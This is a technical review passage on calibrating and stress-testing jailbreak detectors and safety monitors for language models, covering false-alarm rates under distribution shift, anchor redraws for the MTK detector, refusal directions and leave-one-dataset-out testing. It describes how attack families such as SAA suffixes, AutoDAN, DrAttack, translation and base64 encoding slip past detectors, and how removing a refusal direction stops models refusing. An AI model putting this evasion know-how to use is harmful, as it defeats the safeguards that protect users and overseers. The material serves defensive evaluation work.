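*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible gap between the nominal and realised rates into sampling error and shift. Sampling error shrinks as the number of calibration prompts grows. Shift is the largest difference between the score distributions of the calibration prompts and of the harmless inputs in use, and collecting more prompts from the wrong source does not reduce it. The paper's general bound on sampling error is too loose for a 1% target, because with 200 prompts it allows an error of nearly ten percentage points. The beta distribution is the better tool for sampling error.

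### Thresholds from the wrong harmless prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues measured the effect of shift on five detectors: MTK, GradSafe, a linear probe, a perplexity filter and HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in a model's activations. They ran each detector on four chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna), giving 20 detector–model pairs. They set every threshold at α = 0.05 on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated dataset of instructions. Then they counted false alarms on 500 harmless prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain prompts from real users.

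On new Dolly prompts, MTK's false-positive rate for Llama-2 stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat, it was 23.6% for Llama-2, 11.6% for Llama-3, 27.2% for Mistral and 25.2% for Vicuna. GradSafe's rates ranged from 7.8% to 30.4%, and the linear probe's from 12.4% to 19.8%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs exceeded the target, all except HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%.

Tehabsim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They calculated that with 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the measured rate to about 9%, and most pairs exceeded that. MTK raised fewer false alarms with thresholds set on equally small samples from ToxicChat than with the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so undetected attacks among the "harmless" prompts probably don't explain the result either. The most likely cause is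 that real users write differently from the people who write instruction datasets.

For MTK and the linear probe, the scoring reference made the problem worse. Of its 800 harmless examples, 300 came from Dolly. New Dolly prompts resemble these and get low scores, so a threshold set on Dolly prompts was too low for prompts from other sources. This overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because GradSafe and the perplexity filter do not use Dolly for scoring and also exceeded their targets. Builders should still avoid drawing the calibration set from a dataset that also supplied the harmless scoring examples, even if no prompt appears in both.

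### What the correct rate costs in detection

Tehabsim and colleagues then recalibrated on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. MTK's actual false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it now caught far fewer attacks. The table converts the false-alarm rates into daily false alarms for a service that receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day. The detection rate is the mean over twelve attack families.

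| Model | Calibration set and target | Realised rate | False alarms per day | Mean detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Dolly, 5% | 23.6% | 23,600 | 96.5% |
| Llama-2 | ToxicChat, 5% | 5.4% | 5,400 | 57.0% |
| Llama-2 | ToxicChat, 1% | 1.4% | 1,400 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | Dolly, 5% | 11.6% | 11,600 | 93.3% |
| Llama-3 | ToxicChat, 5% | 3.2% | 3,200 | 74.2% |
| Llama-3 | ToxicChat, 1% | 0.6% | 600 | 17.4% |

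If a reviewer needs one minute per alarm, 23,600 alarms would occupy 49 reviewers for an eight-hour day, and 1,400 would occupy three. An operator could reach the 96.5% detection rate only by flagging almost a quarter of harmless prompts.

Results also vary widely between attack families, which the averages don't show. The next table gives MTK's AUROC for four of the twelve families, followed by its detection rate at the 5% threshold from ToxicChat. SAA adds a string of odd characters to a request, AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates automatically, and DrAttack splits a request into innocent-looking pieces.

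| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942 / 11.4% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.850 / 2.6% |
| Translation into Zulu | 0.902 / 3.4% | 0.975 / 75.2% | 0.958 / 68.8% | 0.866 / 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969 / 93.6% | 0.984 / 95.6% | 0.925 / 10.8% | 0.961 / 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922 / 58.4% | 0.960 / 86.2% | 0.928 / 12.4% | 0.957 / 78.8% |

On Llama-3, MTK caught one SAA prompt in 500, although its AUROC for that family was above 0.9. An attack family's scores can lie close together, so a small change in the threshold can decide whether the detector catches nearly all of the family or almost none. On Llama-2, detection of SAA rises from 11.4% to 100% as the realised false-positive rate goes from 5.4% to 7.6%. A 200-prompt calibration set with a 5% target can produce either false-positive rate, so two builders could honestly report 11% and 100%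 detection for the same detector and attack.

The original SAA data repeat a single harmful request with different suffixes. To test whether the result depended on that request, Tehabsim and colleagues attached the suffixes to 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When the researchers removed the suffixes, detection rose to 93.5% and 96.9%, so the suffixes caused most of the misses on these two models.

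At the 1% target, none of the four detectors that read a model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, or more than 9.8% of SAA prompts, on any model. The perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, because SAA suffixes are very improbable text, but it averaged only 8.5% to 17.1% over all attack families. It could still be a useful second detector if the builder divides the false-alarm allowance between the two, since two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless prompts may together flag up to 2%.

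The 1% results are imprecise because the tests used only 500 harmless prompts. A 1% rate is five false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. The tests also used published attacks that nobody had adapted to these detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

### Good ranking, bad threshold

A threshold can fail on new inputs even if the detector still ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones. Luo and colleagues trained a score on BeaverTails prompts and applied it unchanged to other prompts. The score is computed from a model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each token influences others. Paraphrasing lowered AUROC from 0.985 to 0.858, while F1 at the original threshold fell further, from 0.925 to 0.734.

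Because F1 varies with how common harm is, Luo and colleagues also weighted the data so that harmful examples counted for half. The threshold from BeaverTails then gave an F1 within 0.01 of the best possible on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak-style prompts. HiddenDetect and another refusal-based score still fell further short of their best possible F1 after the same weighting.

The false-positive rates are clearer evidence. A threshold set to flag 1% of 500 safe prompts flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts from the same source but only 0.2% of those in WildJailbreak. It caught 3% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, while a threshold that flagged 1% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts would have caught 25%. On JailbreakBench, another test list, the 1% threshold was above every score, so the detector blocked nothing. A false-positive rate well below the target is therefore also a sign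 of a misplaced threshold, and an operator who watches only for complaints about false alarms won't notice it.

Recalibrating the threshold cannot fix a score that no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. When Luo and colleagues encoded both kinds of prompt in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, AUROC fell to 0.51, about what random scoring would give. AUROC distinguishes this problem from a misplaced threshold, as in the example worked by hand, so a builder should measure it on a labelled sample of current traffic before deciding whether to move the threshold or change the scoring examples.

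Even a correctly placed threshold may protect less than its detection rate suggests, because some attacks would have failed anyway. Luo and colleagues put 100 harmful requests into jailbreak templates and sent them to Llama-3.1-8B, which gave harmful answers to 27. At a realised false-positive rate of 5.7%, their filter blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. They hypothesise that the templates weaken the features the score depends on and separately make the model more willing to comply. The finding rests on few successes and on automated judgments of harm, and it did not hold on Mistral, where success was almost unrelated to the score. It is still a good reason to report detection separately for attacks that work on the protected model.

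The most detailed evidence on misplaced thresholds comes from detectors of phishing emails, fraudulent messages that try to obtain passwords or money. Privacy rules often prevent organisations from collecting their own legitimate mail, so they calibrate on old public collections. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) trained three ordinary classifiers on such collections and calibrated them to flag 1% of legitimate mail. On a 2025 dataset, the classifiers flagged 20.2% to 22.9% of legitimate mail. At that rate, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100.

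Even with a threshold above the score of every legitimate email in the calibration set, the best of the three classifiers flagged 8.9% of legitimate mail in the new dataset. All three still separated phishing from legitimate mail well there, with AUROC between 0.977 and 0.989. With thresholds chosen on the new mail, they caught 66% to 74% of phishing at a true 1% false-positive rate. The change in legitimate mail caused the extra false positives. When only the phishing changed, from human-written to machine-written, no method flagged more than 1.2% of legitimate mail.

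Hakim and colleagues propose a detector that scores an email mainly by its similarity to known phishing, so legitimate mail affects only the threshold. The detector lowered the realised rate to 5.4%, a large improvement but still more than five times the target, while catching 86.4% of phishing. If an organisation has its own labelled legitimate mail, they recommend an ordinary trained classifier calibrated on that mail.

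### Which harmless prompts to use

The calibration set should be a random sample of the harmless traffic the detector will screen. If no such sample exists, a broad substitute is safer than a narrow one. In the phishing study, two of the ordinary classifiers flagged 72% and 94% of legitimate mail when calibrated on mail from a single academic mailing list, but 9% and 11% when calibrated on a broader collection. Tehabsim and colleagues likewise found that thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either.

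Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, or look-alikes, need separate treatment. Suppose a threshold flags 1% of everyday prompts and 20% of look-alikes, such as a nurse's questions about fatal doses. If look-alikes make up 2% of harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate is about 1.4% (0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%). The detector would flag one in five questions like the nurse's, even though the overall rate seems acceptable.

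It is better to calibrate on traffic in its natural proportions and to report the false-positive rate on harmless look-alikes separately, with its own limit. If look-alikes made up half of the calibration set, the detector could flag at most 2% of them while flagging only 1% of the set. The threshold would have to rise a long way, and many harmful prompts with similar scores would get through. If the false-positive rate on look-alikes exceeds its limit, adding harmless look-alikes to the scoring reference may lower their scores while letting fewer attacks through than raising the threshold would.

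Real traffic contains some attacks, and unnoticed attacks in the calibration set push the threshold up. Only the highest scores affect τ, so nobody has to label the whole sample. With 10,000 prompts and a 1% target, people can read the prompts in descending order of score, discard the harmful ones and stop once they have found about 100 harmless ones. The score of the last harmless prompt is approximately τ. This takes a few hundred judgments at most, unless attacks are common.

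The ranges in the table above are also too narrow for a sample with many repeated prompts, because ten versions of one user's question carry less information than ten questions from different users. The emails in the phishing study included several rewrites of each original. When Hakim and colleagues took this into account, their confidence intervals became about twice as wide, so they would have needed roughly four times as many emails to bring the intervals back to their original width. Removing near-duplicates and limiting the number of prompts from each user reduces the problem.

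If privacy rules forbid reading any traffic, the operator can still try to recalibrate on unlabelled scores. Hakim and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of incoming mail, assumed that the curve with the lower scores represented legitimate mail, and set the threshold from it. On older collections, the best ordinary classifier then flagged between 0.2% and 3.4% of legitimate mail, against a target of 1%. On the 2025 dataset, ordinary classifiers calibrated on the two broader collections still flagged 5% to 10%. The method is easy enough to be worth trying, but before relying on the result, the operator should have a few hundred messages checked by someone with permission to read them.

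## Testing how far results depend on the chosen examples

A detector's results come from one set of scoring examples, and another set collected just as carefully might have given different results. In the example worked by hand, replacing two of the ten examples made the detector miss a fraud request. A builder can test whether a real detector is similarly fragile by varying the scoring reference and measuring detection each time.

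### The procedure

A redraw test measures how much of a result is due to chance. The builder draws a new scoring reference at random from the same sources, in the same proportions, then measures the detector again, and repeats this many times. Everything else stays fixed, including the test prompts. Many programs derive all their random choices from one number, the seed, so changing it may change the test prompts along with the reference. The builder then can't tell which change affected the result.

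A replacement test measures the effect of particular examples. The builder replaces, say, a quarter of the harmful examples with examples of one attack family. As a control, the builder instead replaces the same quarter with ordinary harmful examples from the original source. Any replacement may change the results somewhat, so the effect of the attack examples is the difference between the results of the two replacements.

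After every change, the builder recomputes the threshold τ from the same calibration set. Otherwise, detection might rise only because the detector flags more of everything. The builder then records the actual false-positive rate and the detection rate for each harm category and attack family.

The number of redraws needed depends on how rare a problem the builder wants to find. If one redraw in ten gives a bad result, twenty redraws will miss the problem 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and fifty will miss it 0.5% of the time. Fifty redraws take little extra compute for a detector that stores activations, because the model processes each prompt once and the builder then selects different subsets. A guard model must be retrained for each redraw, so its builder can probably run only a few.

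The pool must also be much larger than the reference. If a builder has 1,000 harmful examples and uses 800 in each reference, any two redraws share at least 600 of them, so results will vary less between redraws than between references collected independently.

### How MTK turns examples into a score

The most detailed tests of this kind concern MTK, the nearest-neighbour detector with 1,600 stored prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, start from the idea that a jailbreak prompt contains a harmful request but gets the model to comply. Its activations should therefore be close to those of harmful prompts at some layers and to those of harmless prompts at others. The activations of a harmless prompt should stay close to those of other harmless prompts at every layer.

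The stored prompts are called anchors. Of the 800 harmless anchors, 300 come from Dolly, 300 from Alpaca, another instruction dataset, and 200 from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. Zhang and colleagues describe the 800 harmful anchors as drawn evenly from three datasets, but in the released code, Tehabsim and colleagues found 600 from PKU-SafeRLHF and 100 each from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. Anyone who rebuilt the detector from the paper's description would get a different set of anchors, which is a good reason to publish the full list.

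Tehabsim and colleagues write MTK's average rank at each layer, taken over the k = 10 nearest harmless anchors, as:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k)/k

Here m₁ is the number of harmful anchors closer to the prompt than the nearest harmless anchor, m₂ is the number closer than the second-nearest harmless anchor, and so on. If all ten harmless anchors are closer to the prompt than any harmful one, r is 5.5. Each harmful anchor closer than all ten harmless ones adds 1 to r.

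Suppose k is 3 and the nearest anchors are, in order, harmful, harmless, harmful, harmful, harmless and harmless. The harmless anchors are in positions 2, 5 and 6, which average 4.33. The formula gives the same result, because m₁ = 1, m₂ = 3 and m₃ = 3, so r = 2 + 7/3. Only the order of the anchors matters, so doubling every distance would leave r unchanged, but adding a harmful anchor close to the prompt would raise it.

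An isolation forest, an anomaly-detection algorithm, turns these averages into a score. It repeatedly splits the data at random values and gives a high score to any item that takes only a few splits to separate from the rest. Zhang and colleagues train it only on values from harmless prompts, so a prompt can score high if its values of r are unusually high or unusually low.

The score therefore does not measure the degree of harm. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, Tehabsim and colleagues found that prompts from SAA, which adds odd characters to a request, have fewer harmful anchors ahead of their harmless neighbours than ordinary harmless prompts do. These attacks look safer than harmless text when judged by r alone, and MTK can catch them only as anomalies.

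### Redrawing MTK's anchors

Zhang and colleagues varied the anchors themselves. On Llama-2, AUROC averaged over three attacks was 0.838 with 200 harmless and 200 harmful anchors, 0.938 with 800 of each and 0.906 with 1,600 of each. Combining different sources of harmless and harmful anchors gave a mean AUROC of 0.880. They concluded that MTK performs consistently well.

The differences between sources are larger than this conclusion suggests. With harmful anchors from PKU-SafeRLHF, AUROC was 0.929 when the harmless anchors came from Dolly and 0.818 when they came from UltraChat, a dataset of conversations. If harmful and harmless scores followed bell curves of equal width, detection at a 5% false-positive rate would be 67% with Dolly and 36% with UltraChat. Real scores can differ greatly from bell curves, so detection would have to be measured directly.

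Tehabsim and colleagues measured this by running the released code with seeds 0 to 49, recalibrating to a 5% target. Average AUROC changed little, but in every run MTK caught less than 20% of at least one attack family with 50 or more prompts. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%.

The seed in this code controls the anchors, the sample of attack prompts and the isolation forest, so Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the test with the prompts and the forest fixed. SAA detection on Mistral still ranged from 0% to 100% when only the anchors were redrawn. Two people could therefore build MTK from the same datasets, test it on the same prompts and reach opposite conclusions about whether it detects this attack.

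SAA on Mistral is an extreme case. Tehabsim and colleagues caution that the variation between banks (sets of anchors) did not consistently exceed the variation expected from sampling the test prompts. Some of their tests used families with only 19 or 37 prompts, where a difference between two banks might disappear with new prompts. The redraws show that the choice of anchors can matter a great deal, but not that it is usually the main source of uncertainty.

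Zhang and colleagues' code sets one seed for each model. In the redraws, the seed for Llama-2 ranked second among 50 runs by mean AUROC, and those for Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna ranked first. Four seeds picked at random would all rank in the top two less than once in 300,000 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the seeds were selected.

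The published results are close to the best the method produces. With the published seed, MTK caught every SAA prompt on Mistral, while the median detection rate across the 50 seeds was 30.3%. The MTK detection rates given earlier for different thresholds also come from the published seeds, so a typical build would probably do somewhat worse.

A builder can reasonably try several references and keep the best one, but should choose it on one set of attacks and report its performance on another. The report should also include the spread of scores over all redraws of the reference. A small "±" after a score does not show this spread unless the reference changed between runs.

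### Replacing part of the reference

Redraws show that a result varies but not which examples cause the variation. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore replaced 200 of the 600 PKU-SafeRLHF anchors, keeping the bank size and the positions of the replacements the same. The control used other PKU-SafeRLHF prompts as the new anchors, while the targeted version used prompts in the form of SAA attacks that did not overlap with the test prompts. After each replacement, the researchers refitted the isolation forest and recalibrated to a 5% target.

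The table gives detection rates averaged over three banks. "Others" is the mean over the remaining eleven attack families.

| Model | SAA: original | SAA: control | SAA: targeted | Others: original | Others: control | Others: targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
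| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3, the targeted anchors raised SAA detection from almost nothing to 100%, while the control had practically no effect. Only the content of the 200 anchors differed, so the content must have caused the change. Going by the formula for r, putting SAA-shaped anchors in the harmful half probably places many harmful anchors ahead of an SAA prompt's harmless neighbours, which makes the prompt's pattern very unusual.

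This gain came with a drop of about six points in detection of the other families on Llama-3. Average detection across all twelve families still rose from 72.0% to 75.0%, so a builder who looked only at the average would miss the losses.

On Llama-2, there is no sign that the SAA-shaped anchors in particular reduced detection of the other families. Detection fell from 61.0% to 56.4% with these anchors, which on its own would look like another trade-off, but it also fell to 55.5% in the control, which used ordinary replacements.

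On Mistral, the targeted anchors cut detection of the other families by 38 points, to 9.5%, and only about 5 of those points were also lost in the control. Even SAA detection declined. Two variants of the SAA-shaped anchors, which Tehabsim and colleagues label "shuffle" and "random", led to similar losses in the other families, and SAA detection fell to zero with one of them. Detection may have fallen because the new anchors also lie close to many harmless prompts on this model, which would make the harmless patterns vary more and attacks stand out less.

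These results show that adding examples of a missed attack to the scoring reference can make a detector worse at catching other families. They come from one detector and three banks per entry, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The targeted anchors also had the same construction as the attack in the test, so an attacker who changes the construction may again escape detection. Still, a builder should test every family after adding examples. If detection of other families gets worse, a separate detector for the missed attack may be better.

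The same kind of test works for the harmless reference examples. Zhang and colleagues added OR-Bench look-alikes, labelled harmless, to the training data of seven other detectors and kept the same calibration procedure. All seven then raised fewer false alarms on look-alikes, but six also caught fewer attacks. SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to judge the prompt, cut its false-positive rate on look-alikes from 55% to 26% and still caught 99% of attacks. SaP, which marks out a safe region in the model's activations, cut its false-positive rate from 3% to 1%, but its detection rate fell from 73% to 41%.

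Including harmless look-alikes in the scoring reference can therefore hurt performance very little or a lot, depending on the detector. The experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from their resemblance to harmful prompts, because it had no control that added the same number of ordinary harmless prompts.

A handful of examples can change a detector's measured performance. Tehabsim and colleagues found three formatting artefacts among the 800 harmful anchors in the published Llama-2 bank, which often ranked close to SAA prompts. Over 50 draws, banks with more of these artefacts tended to have a higher AUROC for SAA, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean that the two always rise together). Replacing the artefacts with ordinary harmful anchors lowered this AUROC, while replacing ordinary anchors had a much smaller effect.

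Faulty data had made MTK look better at ranking this attack. The artefacts contributed little to its low detection rate at the 5% target. Tehabsim and colleagues demonstrated the effect only on Llama-2. A builder can look for similar faults by reading the anchors that appear most often near each attack family's prompts. An anchor that contains no recognisable request probably shouldn't be in the reference data.

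### Directions computed from prompts

Some detectors condense the whole scoring reference into a single direction. One can picture a model's activations at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Let μ₁ be the average activations over prompts that the model should refuse, and μ₀ the average over harmless prompts. The refusal direction v is the difference between these means, and the simplest score is how far a new prompt's activations h(x) lie along it:

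v = μ₁ − μ₀

s(x) = h(x) · v / |v|

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed v from 128 harmful instructions from four public collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They tested 13 open chat models. When they removed the direction v from a model's activations, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. If only one direction had these effects, the choice of harmful prompts would hardly matter, because any reasonable sample would lead to the same v.

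Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that the choice of examples matters. They computed separate directions for eleven categories of prompt, including hate speech, help with crimes, requests too vague to answer and requests that treat the model as a person. They computed each direction from 32 prompts that call for refusal or another form of non-compliance and 32 harmless prompts. Most categories drew their harmless prompts from one shared pool, so differences between their directions reflect the 32 non-compliance prompts.

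Joad and colleagues compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. But when they redrew the prompts within a single category, the average similarity was between 0.97 and 0.99. A builder who only redrew hate-speech prompts would therefore get nearly the same direction each time, but wouldn't learn whether it works for fraud.

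The typical figure probably overstates the problem for a harm detector, because several of the eleven categories involve no harm. The directions for safety and content policy formed their own group, more similar to each other than to those for vague or impossible requests.

A rough calculation shows how much a similarity of 0.5 could reduce detection. Suppose that, along a direction computed from fraud examples, fraud prompts score an average of three standard deviations above harmless prompts. Along a direction computed from another category, with a similarity of 0.5 to the fraud direction, the gap halves to 1.5 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of the same width in both cases, detection at a 1% false-positive rate falls from 75% to 20%, while AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.86.

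### Why steering results do not settle the question

Joad and colleagues also report a result that seems to point the other way. They steered Gemma by adding a direction to its activations while it answered, and counted how often it refused. At high strength, each of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. For example, the direction computed from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that it is an AI.

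Nearly identical results are expected when a model refuses almost everything, so the lower strengths are more informative. At a medium strength, the model refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction. But directions with similar refusal rates on harmless prompts usually had rates on harmful prompts within a few points of each other. The directions therefore differ in how much they increase refusals at a given strength, but offer much the same trade-off between useful and mistaken refusals.

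To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features most associated with harmful prompts that the model correctly refused, compared with harmless prompts that it answered. Between 878 and 893 of these features, depending on the layer, were on all eleven lists. So the directions may be different mixtures of largely the same features, and any of these mixtures may make the model more likely to refuse.

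This does not make the directions interchangeable in a detector. In steering, researchers change the activations and observe the reply, whereas a detector measures how far the existing activations lie along v. A direction computed from hate speech may work well for making a model refuse fraud requests even if fraud prompts score low along it.

Experiments that removed directions showed larger differences. Joad and colleagues took harmful prompts that each model normally refuses and counted how many it stopped refusing once they removed a direction. On Qwen-7B, the share ranged from 0.9% to 73.5%, depending on which category of prompts they used to compute the direction. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories had a broader effect, ending refusals for 87.1% of the prompts on Qwen, 69.5% on Llama-3 and 81.1% on Gemma.

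The mixture contained 33 or 55 prompts that call for refusal, not many more than the 32 used to compute each single-category direction, so the variety of prompts probably mattered more than their number. Although removing a direction differs from using it to detect harm, the result is a good reason to compute v from many harm categories and then measure detection separately in each.

Varied examples will not help much if an attack removes the signal that the direction measures. HiddenDetect scores a prompt by how similar the model's activations are to a direction that represents refusal. Tehabsim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.09 for this detector against SAA on Llama-3, so harmless prompts usually scored higher than the attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that HiddenDetect caught 83% of prompts from another automated attack on Llama-2, but only 4% after they adapted the attack to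 lower this similarity.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) suggests reading more of the model's layers. Some attacks suppress the refusal signal at the end of processing, but a pattern in earlier activations often persists, and a detector that read more layers did better on several attacks. Such a detector still depends on its examples, so it needs the same redraw and replacement tests.

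## Testing on sources the detector has not seen

Redraw and replacement tests use examples from sources the builder already has, so they cannot show how the detector handles prompts from elsewhere. The usual accuracy test has the same weakness. The builder pools several datasets, trains on a random four-fifths of the prompts and tests on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with a different fifth each time, until every prompt has been tested once. Each round tests the detector on prompts it was not trained on, but every dataset supplies both training and test prompts.

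### How a random split flatters a detector

Prompts from the same dataset tend to look alike. For example, one collection contains short commands and another contains office emails. Many datasets are also entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a detector can give the right label by recognising the dataset, without identifying whether the request is harmful.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails, documents or other data that an AI system reads. Fomin merged two related datasets, leaving 17, of which six are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. Based on the datasets' sizes and proportions of malicious prompts, a program that gave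 every prompt the more common label in its dataset, without using the prompt's text, would be right about 90% of the time.

Fomin's main detector was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin withheld each dataset from training in turn and tested the probe on it. The chance that a random harmless prompt outscores a random malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 8.0 points (Gemma-3-27B) to 16.5 points (Qwen-3.5-2B).

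Six of the datasets come with their own test prompts, which allow a separate comparison for each source. The two columns use different samples of prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
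| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard (context manipulation) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (injections) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The probe flagged 0.8% of harmless office emails when Enron was in its training data and 17.4% when Enron was withheld. A likely reason is that most of the emails left in training carried attacks, so the probe had few harmless emails to learn from. The large gaps for Jayavibhav and Qualifire show that the problem also affects datasets with more than one label.

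Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder and 89.1% using the raw activations, compared with about 6% for random guessing. The method resembles the classifier two-sample test described earlier, but with 18 datasets instead of two. The result shows that a probe could rely on dataset identity, but not that it does, because the datasets also differ in the harms they contain.

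### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's test is called leave-one-dataset-out testing. A builder can run it as follows:

1. Group the datasets by origin, and put any that share prompts, templates or a collection method in the same group. Fomin merged Gandalf with Mosscap because both use the same instructions for guarding a password.
2. Remove one group from the scoring reference, the calibration set and any data used to choose settings.
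3. Train the detector on the remaining groups and set the threshold τ on their harmless prompts.
4. Run the detector on the withheld group. Record the detection rate on its harmful prompts and the false-positive rate on its harmless ones.
5. Put the group back, remove the next one and repeat.

After the test, the builder can train the final detector on all the groups. The test estimates how well the builder's method works on a new source, but it uses detectors trained on fewer groups, which are slightly weaker than the final one.

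Withholding each group in turn requires one training run per group. Each run takes minutes for a linear probe, but retraining a large guard model 17 times may take too much compute. The model's builder could instead withhold only the two or three groups most similar to the traffic the detector will screen.

Step 2 covers settings because they can matter as much as the training data. When Fomin read the activations at the last token before the model's reply, instead of at the end of the user's message, detection rose from 43% to 65% on withheld HarmBench but fell from 71% to 29% on LLMail, a collection of injections in emails. Anyone who picks the token after seeing such results is no longer testing on an unseen source. For the other three models, Fomin chose the layer and token by average accuracy on the withheld datasets, so their true gaps may be somewhat larger than reported. *False Floors*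 (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) found a similar bias in systems that route requests between models. Choosing the comparison model on test data lowered its apparent rate of harmful answers by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points under random splits, and by 4.5 to 11.3 points when whole harm categories were withheld.

The results for each dataset are more useful than the pooled figure. At a fixed cut-off of 0.5, Fomin's probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench, although both consist largely of direct harmful requests. Results for one model are also a poor guide to results for another. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of it.

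AUROC can't be calculated for a dataset with only harmful prompts, because there are no harmless ones to rank them against. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all 17 probes, each trained on different data. These scores may not share a scale. The cut-off with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset, which suggests that some of the fall to 0.912 comes from shifted scores rather than worse ranking. But ranking was also poor on some sources. Within individual datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, AUROC ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, code and tables.

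### Features that depend on one dataset

For a linear probe, the same training runs reveal which features the detector owes to a single dataset. The probe gives each feature a coefficient w, and features with large coefficients affect the score most. Let w₋ᵢ be the coefficient after retraining without dataset i. Fomin defines the feature's retention as:

r = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i

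A value near 1 means that no single dataset accounts for the coefficient. A value near 0 means that removing one dataset brings the coefficient close to zero, and a negative value means that removing one changes its sign. The table gives a worked example with two invented features and three datasets.

| Feature | w, all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
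| Request to ignore the rules | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.90 |
| Unusual line breaks | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 / 3.0 = 0.03 |

The line breaks no longer look like the better sign of an attack once the builder withholds dataset C, even though they have the larger coefficient when it is included. One real feature in Fomin's Llama probe behaved like this, keeping only 3% of its coefficient when the Jayavibhav dataset was withheld. It was active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so simply counting how often it was active on each would have made it look reliable.

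Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients (28%) were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) were on Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary. On Llama, the share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Some of these features may not be shortcuts. Six came from Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks. Even a feature that correctly identifies such attacks would lose its coefficient without Mosscap, because few other examples of them would remain in the training data. Low retention shows that the evidence for a feature comes from one source. To find out whether the feature is related to harm, the builder still has to read the prompts where it is active.

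Deleting the 14 shortcuts changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carry the same information. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies for detectors that fail on new sources, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the attack types and penalising the detector for encoding the dataset's identity. None closed the gap. They changed accuracy on withheld datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, although Fomin did not tune them exhaustively.

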